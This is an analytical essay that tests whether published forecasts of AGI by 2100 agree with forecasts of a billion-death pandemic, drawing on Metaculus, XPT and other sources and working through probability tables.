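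The 95% leaves five futures without AGI. A pandemic can be the reason for one of them only if it comes before AGI and then prevents AGI until 2100. The condition is

P(pandemic comes first and blocks AGI until 2100) ≤ 1 − P(AGI by 2100)

With a 95% probability of AGI, the right-hand side is 5%. The two forecasts therefore conflict only if pandemics that come before AGI and prevent it for the rest of the century account for more than half of the 10% pandemic probability.

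The 5% chance of no AGI by 2100 also has to cover obstacles other than a pandemic. Suppose the forecaster sees a 3% chance that no such pandemic happens but a lasting ban or a technical barrier prevents AGI by 2100. That leaves two percentage points for futures with such a pandemic and no AGI, so the forecasts conflict if the pandemic would have more than a one in five chance of preventing AGI by 2100.

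Few people who expect AGI this century could believe that more than half of pandemics that kill a billion people would delay it past 2100. A pandemic in 2035 would have to delay AGI by 65 years, and even a ten-year delay seems only about 20% likely after a billion deaths. A pandemic in 2095 would have to delay it by only five years, but someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2100 will usually expect it long before 2095.

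For most people, timing alone makes the two forecasts consistent. A 10% risk spread evenly from 2027 through 2099 is about 0.14% a year, which adds up to 5% by 2062. So even if every billion-death pandemic blocked AGI until 2100, the forecasts would conflict only for someone who expected AGI after about 2062. That date would be earlier if the risk were concentrated in the next decade or two.

A much shorter delay can cause AI to miss an earlier deadline, but forecasts with earlier deadlines usually leave a higher probability of missing them. Legg's 65% leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI does not arrive before 2028. The probability of a pandemic in 2027 would have to be extraordinarily high to account for all of that 35%.

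### How much of the risk comes before AGI

The pre-AGI window gives a more useful test than the headline condition. The next table shows the risk of a billion-death pandemic within that window at annual rates of 0.1% and 0.5%. The higher rate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes AI makes every kind of pandemic, including natural ones, five times as likely.

The table also shows how many percentage points an AGI forecast should drop if the forecaster had ignored pandemics and was certain that AGI would arrive at the very end of the window. These figures use the previous section's 85% chance of at least a year's delay.

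| Years until AGI | Pandemic first, at 0.1% a year | Drop in the AGI forecast | Pandemic first, at 0.5% a year | Drop in the AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 2.0% | 1.7 points |
| 15 | 1.5% | 1.3 points | 7.2% | 6.2 points |
| 35 | 3.4% | 2.9 points | 16% | 14 points |

The probability of a billion-death pandemic through 2099 is 7% at the lower rate of 0.1% a year and 31% at the higher rate. For someone who thinks AGI is only 50% likely by the end of the window, the pandemic risk lowers the probability of AGI by half as much. At 0.1% a year, these reductions are smaller than the change that a typical year's movement in the Metaculus median would justify, so a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 can leave out billion-death pandemics without losing much accuracy.

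The same arithmetic applies to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their 50% by 2047 is a forecast for a world without such a pandemic and can't conflict with any pandemic forecast. A forecast for the real world has to account for the chance of disruption. At 0.1% a year, the pandemic risk from 2027 through 2047 is about 2%, which would lower the 50% by at most one point. Accounting for wars and depressions would lower it further.

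Assuming a single date for AGI understates the risk that a billion-death pandemic comes first, because AGI could come much later than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to AGI in one, three, seven and thirty years, which is very roughly the spread on Metaculus. If the pandemic has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes before AGI is 1.0%, compared with 0.4% if AGI comes in exactly four years. Nearly three quarters of the 1.0% comes from the thirty-year case, so forecasters who expect AGI soon should pay most attention to the scenarios where it comes late.

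At the higher rate of 0.5% a year, the risk reaches 10% after 21 years. Someone who accepts that rate but gives 10% for the whole period to 2100 must expect the danger to end almost completely before 2048. Many people who worry about AI and biology expect the next two decades to be the worst, but they would also need a reason to think that almost no risk remains afterwards.

### What happens to the risk after AGI

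If someone expects AGI in four years and assumes a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, 6.6 of the 7 percentage points of risk by 2100 fall after AGI arrives. Their forecast is therefore mostly about conditions that nobody has observed. If they expect AGI in 35 years instead, about half the risk falls after it arrives.

The next table keeps the hazard at 0.1% before AGI and changes it afterwards.

| Years until AGI | Risk by 2100 if the hazard falls to a tenth | If it stays the same | If it triples |
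|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1% | 7.0% | 19% |
| 15 | 2.1% | 7.0% | 17% |
| 35 | 3.8% | 7.0% | 14% |

Two people could agree on every detail of the next four years and still give probabilities of a billion-death pandemic before 2100 that differ by a factor of almost eighteen. More evidence about past epidemics would do little to narrow that gap, because the two people disagree about what advanced AI will do.

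One view is that AGI would give lasting protection, because AI that could design vaccines in days and watch for new pathogens everywhere might make a billion deaths almost impossible. That would imply a low risk by 2100. If AGI comes in four years and the yearly risk of a pandemic that kills a billion people then falls to 0.01%, a 10% risk by 2100 would require a yearly risk of about 2.4% until AGI. That is higher than the 2% yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 35 million people in the World Bank simulations. Someone who expects AGI by 2030, strong protection afterwards and a 10% risk by 2100 therefore needs to revise at least one of these forecasts.

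The opposite view is that AGI would bring new dangers, because many more people could build pathogens before defences were ready. Protection might also depend on one trusted group controlling the most capable systems, which rival governments and companies may not accept. On this view, the years just after AGI could be the most dangerous, and a high probability of such a pandemic before 2100 is consistent with an early date for AGI.

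In the first decade, AI seems more likely to create new pandemic dangers than lasting protection. Lasting protection becomes more plausible later, if societies stay stable enough to build the defences. A forecast of 5% to 10% by 2100 can account for both periods, but the forecaster should be able to say how long they expect the dangerous one to last.

Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic have infected one* (2024) covers roughly this period. The 54 people who answered gave a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic would infect a billion people by then, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 10%. A disease can't kill a billion people without infecting at least that many, so 5% is an upper limit for an engineered billion-death pandemic over the same years. The implied figure is probably far lower, since COVID-19 infected most of humanity and killed about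 0.3% of it. If one in ten engineered pandemics that infected at least a billion people also killed a billion, the chance would be 0.5%.

The question also includes the years before AGI, so its answer doesn't measure how AGI changes the risk. It is due to close at the start of 2036, but the forecast on the site's main AGI question implies a nearly 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2030, which would put the five-year mark after the closing date.

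The median forecasts on other Metaculus questions suggest a fairly ordinary world five years after AGI. The median for population is 8.79 billion. The median for deaths from infectious disease is about 71 per 100,000 people a year, or some six million deaths, though only 14 people answered. A pandemic that killed a billion people in five years would push that rate above 2,000. But these medians can't be used to test forecasts of extreme outcomes, because an outcome has to be at least 50% likely before it determines the median. They are compatible with a 5% or even a 20% chance of disaster.

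A pandemic after AGI could also cause humanity to lose AGI. Advanced AI depends on chip plants, power stations and people who know how to run them, and a severe enough collapse could leave survivors with machines they can't repair and data that slowly decays. They might have to develop AI a second time, with all the dangers of the first. If the chance of such a setback is 10%, and the second attempt has a 10% chance of ending in permanent disaster, the possibility of a setback adds about one percentage point to the total risk.

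In most cases, that argument needs a catastrophe much worse than a billion deaths. Seven people in eight would survive a pandemic that killed a billion, and Europe kept its universities after losing a larger share of its population to the Black Death. The argument also doesn't affect the consistency test, because a forecast of AGI by 2100 would be correct as soon as AGI arrived, even if it later disappeared.

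### Pandemics that AI causes

An AI system might release a pathogen itself or help a person build one. Either would count as an engineered pandemic, and many people would also call it an AI catastrophe. XPT participants listed biological weapons among the ways advanced AI could cause mass death.

Adding a pandemic forecast to an AI forecast can count the same deaths twice, because AI could cause the pandemic. Hadshar reports that the XPT's median forecast for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Someone who accepts the 12% and also gives a 10% chance of a billion-death pandemic could put the chance of at least one of the two from 12% to 22%. The total is 12% if AI causes every such pandemic and 22% if the two events never both happen.

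The overlap also limits the share of AI catastrophes that a forecaster can consistently attribute to engineered pathogens. Every AI catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen is also an engineered pandemic, so such catastrophes can't be more likely than engineered pandemics as a whole. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 0.8% for an engineered pandemic and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. By those figures, engineered pathogens could be the means in at most 38% of AI catastrophes (0.8 ÷ 2.13).

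The biorisk experts gave 3% for engineered pandemics, and the AI experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe. Someone who held both forecasts could attribute at most a quarter of the AI risk to pandemics. But the two groups were mostly different people. An AI expert who thinks half of all AI catastrophes would be pandemics has to give at least 6% for engineered pandemics, double the biorisk experts' figure. The two groups could each be consistent and still disagree strongly with each other.

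Published forecasts differ on whether they count pandemics caused by AGI. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe related to AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070. Half of that comes from people losing control of an AI system, and the other half includes older dangers that AI makes worse. An attack by a terrorist who used AGI to build a pathogen would belong in the second half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider only whether a pandemic would delay AGI, so they leave out any pandemic that AGI releases.

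Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. An estimate of the probability of a billion-death pandemic should include pandemics that AI causes, because the deaths count whatever caused the pandemic. An estimate of how much pandemics might delay AGI should include them only if they happen before AGI, which is possible because weaker AI could help someone cause one. A total for all catastrophes should count each AI-caused pandemic only once.

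### Testing the published forecasts

| Source | AGI by 2100 | Room left for a pandemic to block AGI | Billion-death pandemic by 2100, or nearest equivalent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 74.8% | 25.2% | 1.8% | Passes |
| XPT experts | 87% | 13% | 3.85% | Passes, but different people gave the two figures |
| Metaculus, unweighted | Not asked directly; probably above 90% | A few per cent | 11% | Passes if AGI comes as early as forecast |
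| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 41% | 59% | 5% for pandemics that block AGI until 2100 | Passes; two figures for 2043 conflict unless they describe different worlds |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Assumes no major disruption | Does not apply | None given | Can't be tested |

The XPT forecasts are easily consistent. Even if every pandemic in the superforecasters' 1.8% prevented AGI until 2100, that would account for only a fourteenth of the probability they gave to no AGI by then. This consistency is weak evidence that the pandemic figure still reflects their views. In 2022 they gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, and any of them who now expect it decades earlier than they did then should reconsider the pandemic figure too. They gave no written reasons for their pathogen forecasts, so their assumptions about AI are unknown.

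The answers on extinction by AI suggest how much such an assumption can matter. The superforecasters who took the later survey had previously put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When Hadshar and colleagues asked them to assume AGI by 2070, they put it at 1%. They also gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, so futures with AGI by then account for 0.13 percentage points of the risk (13% × 1%). This is less than the 0.225% total, so the three answers are consistent. They also imply that extinction by AI is about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it. Pandemic risk should depend less on AGI, because natural outbreaks would happen anyway, but no one asked the same forecasters the equivalent question about pathogens.

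The Metaculus forecasts are also consistent, though less obviously. Metaculus has no question on the probability of AGI by 2100, but in early 2025 its forecasters gave only a 1.7% probability to dates after 2199. Its 11% forecast for pandemics is equivalent to about 0.16% a year. With the spread of AGI dates used above, about 1.6 of the 11 percentage points would be for pandemics before AGI, and only some of those pandemics would prevent AGI for the rest of the century. Largely different people answered the questions, so this shows only that one person could hold all the forecasts without contradiction.

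Metaculus's pandemic forecast is harder to explain if AGI is near, because more than nine of its 11 percentage points fall after the date its forecasters expect AGI. They may expect AGI to make pandemics more dangerous, or they may have answered each question without thinking about the other. The same problem applies to the site's larger overall forecast, a 35% chance of a 10% fall in population.

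Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's pandemic and AGI forecasts for 2100 are consistent because they consider AGI fairly unlikely even by then. Removing pandemics from their calculation would raise their probability of AGI by 2100 only from 41% to about 43%. Their forecasts conflict only for 2043, where they give engineered pandemics a higher probability of delaying AGI than of happening, unless the two figures apply to different scenarios.

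Borrowing numbers from another forecast risks inconsistency. Someone who accepts a 5% chance that a pandemic blocks AGI until 2100 can't also believe that AGI is 97% likely by then, because the 5% leaves at most a 95% chance. It is also inconsistent to multiply the probabilities of overcoming several obstacles and get a result higher than the smallest of them.

Forecasters could make these tests much more precise by splitting their estimates. One member of Samotsvety did this for war, separately estimating a probability of about 25% if artificial superintelligence does not arrive. A similar pandemic forecast would give separate probabilities for the years before and after AGI, and identify AI-caused pandemics separately in each.
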